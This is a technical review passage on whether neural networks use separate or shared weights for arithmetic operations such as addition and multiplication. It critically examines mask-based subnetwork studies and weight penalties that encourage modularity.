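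If α is too small, useless weights survive in both masks and the two operations seem to share them, while too large an α removes weights that the operations need. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task. They raised α until accuracy began to drop, then lowered it until the masked network kept, for example, more than 95 per cent of its original accuracy.

### One network for sums and products

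The task was to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, and both operations shared the same outputs. Csordás and colleagues used a five-layer feedforward network with 2,000 units per layer and more than 12 million weights. They also used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and discards. The LSTM had 256 hidden units, received the same input at three successive steps, and produced its answer at the last. They trained each network for 20,000 steps and each mask for another 20,000, and repeated everything ten times.

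In both kinds of network, the two masks shared a larger proportion of weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. One would expect this if both operations use the same input digits and outputs but are calculated differently in between. Csordás and colleagues suggest that some of the shared weights in the first and last layers may also switch the network between operations.

Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, perhaps because the tens digit of a product takes more steps to compute. For two numbers 10a₁ + a₀ and 10b₁ + b₀, the tens digit of the sum is a₁ + b₁ plus a carry of 0 or 1, modulo 10. The tens digit of the product is a₁b₀ + a₀b₁ plus a carry of up to 8, modulo 10. For 23 × 47 = 1,081, this is 14 + 12 + 2 = 28, which gives 8. A network that multiplied this way would also have to add modulo 10, so it could in principle use its addition circuit for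 part of each multiplication.

One mask is about 3.8 times the size of the other, so their intersection over union could not exceed 1/3.8, or about 0.26. The amount of sharing also changed with network size, even among networks large enough for the task, so no single percentage describes the overlap between addition and multiplication.

Accuracy is easier to interpret. The table gives it in per cent, averaged over the ten runs. Guessing both digits would score 1.

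| Network | Weights in use | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | addition mask | 100 | 0 |
| Feedforward | multiplication mask | 1 | 100 |
| Feedforward | all except the addition mask | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward | all except the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 |
| LSTM | addition mask | 100 | 3 |
| LSTM | multiplication mask | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | all except the addition mask | 2 | 6 |
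| LSTM | all except the multiplication mask | 1 | 2 |

With either mask applied, each network still performs that mask's operation perfectly but almost always gets the other one wrong. When the operator input specifies the other operation, the feedforward network performs the one whose weights it kept, so it returns a sum instead of a product or a product instead of a sum. The LSTM usually returns a number that is neither the sum nor the product. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that the two operations are more intertwined in the LSTM.

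### What a mask trained on additions leaves out

The masked feedforward network adds whichever operator it is given, but this is much weaker evidence for a separate adder than it seems, because the mask was trained only on addition. The "multiply" input was zero throughout that training, so its weights had no effect on any answer and the penalty removed them. The penalty also removed any deeper weights that matter only when the "multiply" input is on. The masked network would therefore ignore that input however the original network was organised.

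Network B from the previous section shows this. It has no separate adder and uses one shared sum to add and subtract. With only the weights in its addition mask, it returns 10 for 7 − 3, which is the same failure seen in the feedforward network.

The zero in the table's first row fits this account. A network that always adds gets a product right only when a + b and ab are equal modulo 100, as with 2 + 2 and 2 × 2. This is equivalent to (a − 1)(b − 1) = 1 modulo 100, which 40 of the 10,000 pairs satisfy, so the expected score is 0.4 per cent.

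A similar doubt applies to the LSTM's invalid answers, which may result from the missing "add" signal. The "add" input was always on while the mask was trained on additions, so its weights acted as a constant. Asking the LSTM to multiply removes that constant, and its gates may then take values they never took in training. One could check this by giving the masked LSTM two numbers with neither operator input on. If it still adds correctly, the missing signal cannot explain the invalid answers.

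The rows with a mask's weights removed are more informative. Without the addition weights, the feedforward network still gets 69 per cent of products right but only 13 per cent of sums. If both operations used a single circuit, removing these weights would have broken multiplication too. So in this network, most products do not depend on the weights that addition needs.

The reverse does not hold, since removing the multiplication weights ruins both operations. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights ruins both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the separation is limited. Shared weights in the first and last layers could account for all the damage, but testing this would require removing only the weights that multiplication does not share with addition. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues describe the experiment as finding that different subnetworks arise for each operation.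 That description is accurate for the masks, but the removal tests support it only in the feedforward network, and only in one direction.

The masks may have separated stored answers rather than sub-circuits for addition and multiplication. The task has only 20,000 possible questions, and Csordás and colleagues drew their training questions at random from them. At 128 questions per step, each would appear about 128 times during training. A network with 12 million weights could store the answers, and any two groups of stored answers might rely on partly different weights, even if both groups were additions. Training masks on two random halves of the addition questions would test this.

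Another of their experiments supports this worry. They trained transformers on school mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty, including adding or subtracting two numbers, and then trained masks on the easy problems alone. The masked networks did worse on hard problems in all five types tested, although the same rules govern easy and hard ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the hard problems rely on weights of their own. But a version of the operator problem applies here too. Hard problems may contain longer numbers, for instance, and a mask trained on short ones would remove any weights that handle the extra digits.

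They found a similar drop on a set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". Lepori and colleagues point out that these masks targeted groups of examples, and that nobody had searched the network for a part that carries out "repeat".

### Learning to add twice

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses the same weights for the same operation on different inputs. The task was to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, using 80 input units and 40 output units, none of them shared between the pairs. The feedforward network handled one pair at a time. One LSTM received both pairs together for six steps. Another received one pair for three steps and then the other for three, without a memory reset in between.

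Both pairs used the same operation and range of numbers, so one adder would have been enough, but the masks shared few weights. The next table gives accuracy in per cent after removing each mask's weights.

| Network | Weights removed | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | mask for a + b | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | mask for c + d | 92 | 21 |
| LSTM, pairs together | mask for a + b | 2 | 100 |
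| LSTM, pairs together | mask for c + d | 99 | 2 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | mask for a + b | 4 | 96 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | mask for c + d | 99 | 3 |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation between the two additions. It is much cleaner than the one between addition and multiplication, where removing either mask made the LSTM lose both operations.

The weights leading out of a and b serve only a + b, so removing them is bound to ruin that sum. The accuracy on c + d is more informative. If the hidden layers used a single adder for both sums, removing the weights in the first mask would have ruined c + d too, but its accuracy barely changed.

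Csordás and colleagues also removed the masks' weights from the hidden layers only, keeping the weights the full task needed in the first and last layers. In the LSTM that saw both pairs together, accuracy was 16 per cent on the targeted sum and at least 97 per cent on the other. In the feedforward network, accuracy fell to 7 or 8 per cent on the targeted sum and to about 62 per cent on the other. The two adders in the feedforward network were therefore less independent than the first table suggests, although each sum still relied much more on its own hidden weights.

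In a further variation, Csordás and colleagues left the first and last layers complete and again removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers. The network still got around 90 per cent on both sums, including the one whose weights they had removed. They say the cause is unclear, but suspect that the network contained several sub-circuits that could each add fairly well. The complete first and last layers would connect to all of these, whereas masked ones would connect only to those the mask had selected. If so, the network contains more than two adders, and each mask picks out one sufficient adder rather than everything that adds.

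To test whether the method can detect sharing, the researchers took a trained feedforward network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

### Why the network did not reuse its adder

Csordás and colleagues propose that ordinary networks have trouble learning to move data to the right place. For one adder to handle both pairs, the first layers would have to present c and d in the same form as a and b, and the last layers would have to send each answer to its own outputs. The same weights both move a number and transform it, so a number that arrives by a different route will usually arrive in a different form. Only weights with a special structure would avoid this, and training rarely produced them in their experiments.

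In the copying test, one set of hidden weights could handle both sums after the copy. The architecture therefore allows reuse, but training alone did not produce it.

A simpler explanation is that training did not favor sharing one adder between the two pairs. The input weights for the two pairs start at different random values, so the pairs reach the hidden layers in different forms from the first step. The training error falls just as well with a separate adder for each sum, and a network with millions of weights to spare has room for a second one.

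In another experiment from the same study, Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of tasks, each using handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a new way. After each task they froze the weights it used, but they let the network relearn its first layer every time. A new first layer could have undone the shuffling and passed the image on to the old hidden layers. However, the tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights while the network had free capacity, and sharing rose only once that ran out. The later layers shared far more when the masks for a new task started with a high probability of selecting old weights and a low probability of selecting unused ones. The network could therefore learn to route new tasks through old layers when the starting probabilities favoured it. The researchers note that in practice one rarely knows in advance which weights should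 be reused.

The two arithmetic experiments also differ from each other in two ways at once. Addition and multiplication are different operations that share inputs and outputs, while the two sums are the same operation with separate inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. To separate these influences, one could train a network with two operator tokens that both mean "add". If the masks for the two tokens differed as much as those for addition and multiplication, the difference would not be due to the operations.

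In similar later work, *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer on two tasks that both use the remainder of a divided by 29. One task also uses the remainder of b divided by 31, and the other uses the remainder of c divided by 23. They trained masks to find the units that compute each remainder. Removing the units for a reduced accuracy to under 4 per cent on both tasks. Removing the units for b reduced it to 3 per cent on the task that uses b and 28 per cent on the other. Removing the units for c reduced it to 5 per cent on the task that uses c and 48 per cent on the other.

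The transformer therefore seems to have used the same mechanism for a in both tasks, where a was in the same input position. The mechanisms for b and c were only partly separated, since removing the remainder cut accuracy by more than half even on the task that did not need it. Some small transformers also use one adder for both numbers and variables.

Transformers have an advantage here, because each layer applies the same weights at every position in the sequence. As Csordás and colleagues explain, a transformer could compute a × b + c × d by applying one multiplier at two positions in the same layer. It would need two multipliers for a × b × c, because the second multiplication needs the result of the first and so takes place in a later layer, with different weights.

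### Whether masks find a sub-circuit or build one

Choosing which of a network's millions of weights to keep is a powerful form of training, even though the mask doesn't change the values of the weights it keeps. In 2019 Zhou and colleagues showed that a mask can make a network of random, untrained weights perform well above chance on simple tasks. The network had no sub-circuit for the task beforehand, so the mask must have created one. A mask trained on addition might likewise create a sub-circuit for addition that the intact network never used.

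Csordás and colleagues checked whether a mask had created a new way of adding by masking only half of a network's layers. If it had, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly in nearly all their tests, including those on the feedforward network that adds and multiplies. The exception was the large feedforward network on the two sums when its early layers were masked. A smaller version of that network did not show this larger drop. They suggest that the large network combined several routes to each answer and that the masks had cut some of them in half.

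In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) measured specialisation in their paired recurrent modules using masks that kept only the highest-scoring 5 per cent of weights. They checked that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on untrained ones. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the trained network itself relies on the weights a mask selects.

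Lepori and colleagues tested this more directly in *Break It Down*. Their networks had to pick the one image out of four that broke a rule. In one version, an image followed the rule if it contained two shapes, one inside the other and touching it. They trained one mask to detect "inside" and another to detect "touching". Each mask had to pass the retention test and the ablation test on questions that depended on either "inside" or "touching".

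The experiments used three combinations of visual rules with two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and two kinds of grammatical agreement with a small language model, BERT-Small. That gave 16 combinations of a network, a task and a part of the rule. All 16 showed a statistically significant difference in the retention test, but only 8 did in the ablation test. For example, when ResNet50 had to judge both whether shapes were touching and how many there were, it used a compact part of the network for touching, but its ability to judge number seemed to be spread more widely.

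A control experiment shows why the second test, ablation, matters. Lepori and colleagues ran the same mask training on networks with random weights. The masks still passed the retention test, so a mask can create a subnetwork that passes it even in a network that has learned nothing. But removing the masks' weights from the random ResNet50 reduced accuracy on both kinds of question to chance, and in the random BERT-Small it often produced the reverse of the expected pattern. In 3 of the 10 comparisons between trained and random networks, the ablation results did not differ significantly. All three were in ResNet50, for both parts of the "inside and touching" rule and for number when combined with touching.

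This control somewhat favored the trained networks. For each trained network and each part of a rule, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 settings of the mask training and chose the one with the best ablation score on validation data. They reused those settings for the random networks without a separate search. Their masks also had more freedom than the arithmetic masks, because they trained them on questions about "inside" alone, which the original network had never had to answer. Csordás and colleagues trained the arithmetic masks on questions from the network's own training set.

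How much masks vary between searches depends on the function. In a ResNet50 trained on "inside" and number, three masks for "inside" had an overlap (intersection over union) of at least 0.96 in every layer, while three masks for number had overlaps between 0.13 and 0.52. The overlap between the two functions was lower still in every layer, from 0.03 to 0.32. But Lepori and colleagues calculated it using only the weights that all three masks for each function shared. The masks for number shared few weights, which by itself keeps the overlap between functions low.

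The arithmetic masks do only moderately well by the standard of *Break It Down*. All of them pass the retention test, but masks can pass that test even in random networks. In the ablation test, removing the feedforward network's addition mask gives a clear result, leaving multiplication at 69 per cent and addition at 13 per cent. Removing its multiplication mask, or either mask in the LSTM, gives no useful difference. The masks for the two sums pass both tests easily.

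There is also evidence that masks cannot create arbitrary computations. In a circuit-probing study, Lepori and colleagues trained a transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113, then searched it for a part that computes b², which the task doesn't require. The mask identified b² with 55 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent. Ordinary probes read b² from the network's activity with 100 per cent accuracy, because anything that identifies b also determines its square. Removing the weights selected by the failed search still destroyed the network's performance. A drop in accuracy after removing weights is therefore little evidence that they compute a variable if the mask could not identify that variable.

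The most direct way to check a mask search is to run it on a network whose workings are already known. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) used a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It compiled four string operations, such as copying and reversing, and trained masks on the units' activity instead of on the weights. The masks recovered every unit of the compiled circuits. In an ordinary transformer trained on ten such operations, where the true circuits are unknown, the mask for repeating a string could also copy one, which makes sense because repeating a string means copying it twice. Each compiled circuit carried out a single operation, so recovering them shows that a mask can discard idle parts. Correctly dividing a working network between two operations that share some of its weights is a harder problem.

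## Five arithmetic rules learned together under pressure to use few weights

The networks of Csordás and colleagues had millions of weights, more than enough to hold a second adder. Shi and colleagues instead trained a network on five arithmetic rules at once, with a penalty that pushes every weight towards zero. They report that the penalty makes different rules rely on different weights, especially close to the output. Their measurements inside the network support this claim better than their tests on extracted parts, because the design guarantees some of the test results.

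### Seven-bit sums, products and squares

The network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 127, a and b, each written as seven binary digits, or bits. It computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once, with a separate block of seven output units for each rule. Answers longer than seven bits lose their leading bits, so all five rules are arithmetic modulo 128. For a = 100 and b = 50, the sum 150 becomes 22 and the product 5,000 becomes 8.

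There are 16,384 possible pairs of numbers. Each run drew 5,000 of them, trained on half and kept the other half for testing. Most experimental conditions had 30 runs. Training minimised

average error on the five rules + l × (average of |w| in each weight matrix, summed over the four matrices)

where l is the strength of the penalty. A penalty on |w| is called an L1 penalty or Lasso.

Accuracy in this experiment means the proportion of correct bits, so even a poor network can score well. The second-lowest bit of a square, for instance, is always 0, because every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. A network that always output 0 for every bit would score about 50 per cent on a + b, 57 per cent on ab and a(a + b), and 69 per cent on the two squares.

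Some of the trained networks were not far above this level. One of the 120 networks that Shi and colleagues used to test whether parts could be chained together got only 78 per cent of bits right on a(a + b). If errors on different bits were independent, it would get all seven bits right on about 18 per cent of questions. A search for a part of that network that computes a(a + b) would probably fail.

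### Scoring every weight on every rule

To find the weights that matter to a rule, Shi and colleagues set one weight q to zero, leave everything else alone, and measure how much the seven outputs for that rule change:

S(r, q) = average over inputs of ‖f_r(x) − f_r(x with q removed)‖²

Here f_r(x) is the block of outputs for rule r, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared changes. Each of the 194,700 weights gets a score this way. The mask for a rule keeps the weights whose scores are in the top quarter of their matrix and above one billionth.

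The floor lets the masks shrink. If the penalty has made 95 per cent of a matrix irrelevant to addition, most of the weights in the top quarter score practically zero, and the floor discards them. The smallest mask for a(a + b) kept about 1.1 per cent of the network's weights.

This method ranks weights without training anything, so it is much less able than a learned mask to build a sub-circuit that the network never had. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring weights one at a time can miss duplicates.

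The second scoring method takes less computation. It uses the slope of the outputs with respect to each weight to estimate the effect of removing that weight, and it produced a similar pattern of results.

### Keeping only one rule's weights

For the retention test, Shi and colleagues kept the weights in one rule's mask in all four matrices at once and set the rest to zero. They left the biases, the constants added at each unit, unchanged. Across 30 runs, the remaining network kept much of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on the other four.

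Accuracy here is relative, meaning the masked network's accuracy divided by the full network's. This understates the loss, because a network could get many bits right by answering 0 everywhere. In a small side experiment with three networks, the masked networks kept 95 per cent of full accuracy on average. The full networks got 76.4 per cent of bits right, so the masked ones got about 73 per cent. Answering 0 everywhere would get about 60 per cent, and measured from that level, the masks preserved roughly three quarters of what the networks had learned.

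The drop on the other four rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because the separate output blocks guarantee it. The addition mask never keeps a weight into the ab block, because such weights score exactly zero for addition. That block then outputs only its biases, which give the same answer to every question. This would happen even if the hidden layers used the same weights for sums and products.

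In Shi and colleagues' design, the accuracy left on omitted rules can only reflect how often one fixed answer happens to be right, although they suggest that it reflects overlap between the rules' computations.

A more revealing test would combine the hidden weights from the multiplication mask with the output weights from the addition mask. If this hybrid could still add, the two operations would share the parts of the hidden layers that matter. Another useful test would remove the hidden weights that only multiplication uses and then check all five rules.

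The same problem affects their other experiments with masks. They repeated the test with five logical rules, such as AND and OR, and with images of handwritten digits in place of binary numbers. They also trained a small transformer on the original five arithmetic rules, with each number as one token and two layers of attention, each followed by a small feedforward network. In 23 runs, its masks again preserved their own rules better than the others, though the margin varied by rule. The transformer also has a separate block of outputs for each rule, so this result shows that a selected part of its weights can be enough for one rule, but not that the rules use different parts of its inner layers.

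Shi and colleagues also used the same held-out questions to choose the masks and to test them, as they point out. Accuracy on new questions may therefore be slightly lower than reported.

### Fewer weights, and fewer rules per weight

The effect of the penalty doesn't depend on the other rules' outputs, so it is easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues compare penalty strengths labeled 0, 1, 5 and 10, which correspond to l = 0, 0.2, 1 and 2 in the formula above. With no penalty, a mask containing a quarter of the weights only partly preserved its rule. At strength 1, masks of about the same size did substantially better. At strength 5, far smaller masks were nearly as accurate as the full network.

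The penalty therefore concentrates each rule into fewer weights, but all five rules could still depend on the same few weights. To measure how separate the rules are, Shi and colleagues calculate how unevenly each weight's importance is spread over the rules.

They first divide each score by the average squared size of that rule's outputs, so that a rule with larger outputs doesn't dominate. A weight outside a rule's mask counts as having no importance for that rule. Let A be the weight's total importance over the five rules, and let p₁ to p₅ be the rules' shares of it. The concentration of the weight is

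z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

| Number of rules the weight serves equally | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration z | 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0 |

The modularity score M for a weight matrix is the average of z over its weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its total importance:

M = (sum of A × z) / (sum of A)

After 5,000 passes through the training data, the median M in networks without the penalty was 0.278 for the weights into the first hidden layer, 0.375 for those into the second and 0.277 for those into the third. With the penalty at strength 1, it was 0.440 for the second layer and 0.481 for the third. At strength 5, M for the weights into the third layer rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes to 0.883 after 5,000. A value of 0.883 would result if about four fifths of the importance belonged to weights that serve a single rule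 and the rest to weights that serve two rules equally. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874, so the effect had levelled off. The weights into the second layer reached intermediate values, and those into the first stayed only weakly specialised.

Even unrelated masks would give an M above zero, because many weights would fall into just one mask by chance. If each of the five masks kept a random quarter of the weights, all with equal scores, M would be about 0.51. Networks with a weak penalty or none scored below this, so their rules shared important weights more than unrelated masks would. But smaller masks overlap less by chance, and random masks that each kept 2 per cent of the weights would give an M of about 0.95. The figure of 0.883 still means that most of the importance near the output belonged to weights that served mainly one rule. Drawing random masks of the same sizes from the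 weights that survived the penalty could show how much of this is due to small masks.

### Specialised near the output

The separate outputs may also explain why specialisation increases with depth. M excludes the output weights, which each belong to one rule by design, but the third hidden layer connects directly to them. If the penalty removes all of a unit's output weights except those into the a + b block, each of the 300 weights into that unit can affect only addition and so gets a concentration of 1.

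The network would still have learned this, since nothing in the design assigns hidden units to rules. But it may apply only to the last step of the calculation. The second hidden layer could perform one shared calculation, and different units in the third layer could then pick out what each answer needs.

Sharing is unsurprising at the input end of the network. Each weight into the first hidden layer carries one bit of a or b. Four of the five rules need a (all but b²), and four need b (all but a²). A network could still give each rule its own first-layer units, but it would need several copies of the same connections.

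Shi and colleagues propose that each successive layer makes the effects of different rules easier to tell apart, so the penalty can assign weights to single rules more cleanly in later layers. This may well be true, but the position of the outputs would also favour this pattern.

Adding a sixth block of outputs that also has to learn a + b could help separate the two explanations. The two addition blocks should rely on different third-layer weights if separate outputs are enough to produce specialised weights, and on mostly the same ones if specialisation depends on the operation. Another test would be to use the same outputs for all the rules, with an operator token indicating which rule to apply.

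### Giving one rule priority

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues favoured one rule at a time by counting its error five times as heavily as the error on each of the others. Favouring ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five rules, while favouring a + b reduced accuracy on all five. Favouring either square improved accuracy on that square but reduced average accuracy on the other rules.

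Changes in accuracy on the favoured rule had a correlation of 0.78 with changes in the size of its mask, across 150 pairs of runs. Favouring ab or a(a + b) also enlarged the masks for the other rules. Part of the reason may be that a larger error term makes the fixed penalty relatively weaker, so the network can use more weights overall. Repeating the experiment with the penalty raised in proportion would help test this.

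Shi and colleagues also found that masks were more selective when favouring a rule had helped the other rules than when it had harmed them. They measured selectivity as a mask's relative accuracy on its own rule minus its average relative accuracy on the other four. The finding may partly reflect how selectivity is calculated, because the other four blocks give fixed answers. If a fixed answer gets 57 per cent of bits right, its relative accuracy is 0.63 when the full network scores 90 per cent, but 0.71 when the full network scores 80 per cent. Anything that makes the full network worse at the other rules therefore lowers the mask's measured selectivity, even if nothing else changes.

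### Chaining the parts to compute a(a + b)

If the masks contain working arithmetic parts, it should be possible to combine them. Shi and colleagues tried this with a(a + b), which can be calculated from the other rules in two ways.

In the first route, the addition part receives a and b. The experimenters round each of its seven outputs to 0 or 1 and pass the result, along with a, to the multiplication part. In the second route, one part computes a² and another computes ab. The experimenters round both answers and pass them to the addition part. For a = 100 and b = 50, the first route adds to get 150, which is 22 modulo 128, then multiplies 22 by 100 to get 2,200, which is 24 modulo 128. The second route adds 16 and 8, the values of a² and ab modulo 128, and also gets 24. Dropping the leading bits along the way doesn't change the answer, because the last seven bits of a sum or product depend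 only on the last seven bits of the numbers that go into it.

The parts kept their learned weights throughout. Both routes recovered much of the full network's accuracy on a(a + b), and matched or exceeded it at strengths 5 and 10. The first route did slightly better on average at all four strengths, perhaps because it involves only one intermediate answer that could be wrong.

This shows that the extracted parts can be useful outside the network they came from, but not that the network ever connected them this way. The experimenters decided which part came first, rounded the intermediate answers and returned them to the input, which a feedforward network cannot do by itself. The network had also learned a(a + b) during training, so this was not a new problem for it, and learning it may have shaped the weights that add and multiply.

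It is also doubtful that the test depends on separate parts. In the first route, the multiplication part receives (a + b) modulo 128 and a. If a and b are random numbers from 0 to 127, both inputs are too, so the multiplication part gets the kind of input it was trained on. Any system that adds and multiplies accurately would pass, including two lookup tables or the whole unmasked network used twice. Recomposition also worked in networks trained without the penalty, although their masks were much larger. Running the same chain with the unmasked network would show what the masks contribute.

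When the chain beats the full network's own answer, the network can compute a(a + b) more accurately by adding and multiplying in two separate passes than it does in one. It is therefore not making full use of its adder and multiplier for the composite rule.

### Why a price on weights can separate operations

Training only rewards a network for giving the right answers, so it is not obvious why it should keep operations apart. Network C, the hand-built network that stores its sum and difference in mixed form, shows how a penalty on weights can favor separation. C needs four output weights of size 1/√2, or about 0.71, to recover the two answers from its two mixed units. If each unit held one answer, two weights of size 1 would be enough.

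The squares of the weights add up to 2 in both versions, so an L2 penalty, which is based on squared weights, is the same for both. The absolute values add up to 2.83 in the mixed version and 2 in the unmixed one, so an L1 penalty is lower when the answers are kept apart.

L1 is also better at removing connections altogether. It pushes each weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight is, so useless connections reach zero. L2's push is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks and leaves many small connections in place.

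As one would expect, Shi and colleagues found that at strength 5, L1 and a similar penalty on the square root of |w| gave small masks that preserved their rules, as well as high values of M in the later layers. L2 gave larger masks, lower accuracy on the target rule and lower M. But the same strength doesn't mean the same pressure to use few weights. A weight of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the L1 penalty but only 0.0025 to the L2 penalty, so the L2 networks may have been under much less pressure.

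They also argue mathematically that L1 can recover the right set of weights for each task. The argument applies to a simplified linear model, and only if the weights a task needs are easy enough to distinguish from the others. They present it as an interpretation of their results, not as a proof about the networks they trained.

Other experiments support the idea that L2 is not enough. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a network with three hidden layers to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. They added random noise to the units' activity during training. Constant-size noise, which they show is equivalent to an L2 penalty in a network with one hidden layer, left the four calculations mixed together. Noise that grew with a unit's activity divided the network into four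 groups of units, one for each function.

The average extra error from this second kind of noise depends on each squared outgoing weight multiplied by a power of the unit's activity. A network can therefore reduce the error by lowering its units' activity or by keeping the weights small. Stronger noise separated the functions more clearly but made the answers less accurate. The four functions also had nothing in common, whereas sums and products of the same two numbers could have much in common.

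The idea that penalising connections leads to modules is older than these experiments. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved networks on a problem with a left half and a right half. When selection rewarded performance alone, the networks never divided into left and right modules. When it also penalised connections, they divided this way in 56 per cent of trials. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) extends the idea to trained networks by giving units positions in space and penalising long connections more than short ones.

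However, Clune and colleagues also found that penalizing connections made the wiring more modular even on problems with no separate parts. Some of the structure in a sparse network may therefore come from the penalty, regardless of what the network computes.

### Shared parts when weights are scarce

Pressure to use few weights can encourage sharing as well as separation. Two adders use more weights than one, so reusing steps that several rules need can reduce a penalty on weights. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment with shuffled handwritten digits, tasks began to share more weights only when free capacity ran out. A penalty on weights should therefore favour shared parts where rules have steps in common, and separate parts where mixing would require extra connections. A network with shared early layers and specialised later ones would fit this pattern.

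Learning several rules in one network can also reduce accuracy. In the side experiment, networks that learned all five rules got 76 per cent of bits right, compared with 87 per cent for networks with hidden layers of the same size that each learned a single rule. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, although the training was short and used only 1,000 examples. Shi and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who connect the emergence of modules in recurrent networks with task demands and available capacity.

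### Questions that fall into clusters

Units can also specialise with almost no pressure on the weights, if the inputs fall into distinct groups. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained multilayer perceptrons with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on artificial data in 25 clusters. Each cluster had its own centre, and within it the right answer depended on a single direction, meaning one combination of the inputs. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to learn which cluster each input belonged to as well as which direction mattered there.

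Among the ReLU units that contributed appreciably to the answer, 16 per cent had weights that pointed almost entirely along the centre and the relevant direction of one cluster. None did when the weights were randomly oriented. About two thirds of these specialised units also had more than half of their squared activity on inputs from their own cluster. In a second experiment with 50 clusters, 22 per cent of the contributing units were specialised, and more than 99 per cent of those had most of their squared activity on their own cluster.

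Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer whose weights start out very small. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so the units barely affect one another, and each turns towards whatever direction best predicts the answer by itself. Directions that combine several clusters are unstable, so each unit moves towards a single cluster, determined by its random starting weights.

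A network needs at least one unit in every cluster, and each unit is equally likely to end up in any of them. With K clusters, K × ln(K/η) units are enough to cover them all with probability at least 1 − η. For five clusters, 32 units give at least a 99 per cent chance of this.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that specialisation also has a benefit in this setting. As the number of clusters grows, a suitably constrained network can learn from far fewer examples than methods that must use one set of features for every cluster. The proof assumes one can find the network with the smallest training error, and doesn't show that ordinary training will find it.

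This theory cannot explain the results of Shi and colleagues, because their network answers all five rules for every pair of numbers, so no group of inputs is specific to addition or multiplication. The theory is more relevant to networks with an operator token, where sums and products form two groups of questions. But the proof assumes that each cluster has its own relevant direction, at right angles to the others, while sums and products depend on the same digits. The experiments also measured the direction of the units' weights and when the units were active. These measurements do not by themselves show that a cluster depends on its specialised units.

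### Modules that do not specialise

If separate parts are useful, one approach is to build them into the network and let training determine what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this with about 20,000 models and between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, each rule was a different weighted sum of two inputs, and an extra input specified which rule to apply. The number of modules always equalled the number of rules, so each module could have learned exactly one rule.

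The experimenters compared four designs. The first was a single undivided network. In the second, the modules used both the numbers and the rule to calculate how much each should contribute. In the third, the modules used only the rule. In the fourth, the experimenters assigned one module to each rule in advance.

The design with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, especially when there were many rules, so specialisation helped. But networks that had to learn the assignment didn't develop this specialisation in training. Some modules went almost unused while others handled several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Making the choice of module depend only on the rule helped a little. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment still generally beat undivided ones, but often by a small margin. With only a few rules, undivided networks were sometimes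 just as good or better.

Limiting the connections between modules does not reliably make them specialise either. Béna and Goodman's paired modules specialised strongly only when hardly any connections remained between them.

These failures contradict the results of Shi and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Mittal and colleagues tested whether the rules matched boundaries drawn by the experimenters, whereas Shi and colleagues looked for specialised weights anywhere in an undivided network. A module that handles two rules could still use different weights for each. Mittal and colleagues suggest that modular networks need some further pressure to specialise, such as a penalty for using the modules unequally. The L1 results suggest another candidate, an L1 penalty on the weights inside and between the modules. Scoring those weights for each rule could then show whether the rules had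 separated within a module, even if the modules had not specialised.

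## Addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo a prime in one transformer

Addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo a prime are close to being one problem, because a network that recoded its inputs in the right way could do all three with a single adder. This is therefore the setting where small networks would benefit most from sharing machinery between operations. Researchers have looked for such sharing in transformers that read an operator token and compute one result at a time, and in transformers with no operator token that compute the results of two or three operations at once, through separate outputs.

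### How one adder could serve three operations

Subtraction is the easy case, because a − b equals a + (−b), and −b modulo p is p − b. When numbers are represented as points on a circle, as in the clock scheme described earlier, changing b to −b reflects its point, which changes the sign of the sine but leaves the cosine the same. An adder that works on cosines and sines can therefore subtract if an earlier step flips the sign of b's sine.

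Multiplication requires discrete logarithms, the exponents that turn products into sums. For p = 7, the powers of 3 include every nonzero number modulo 7, so 3 is a generator. The table lists the exponent for each number.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

We can multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7 by adding their base-3 logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5. Then 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 6 = 12.

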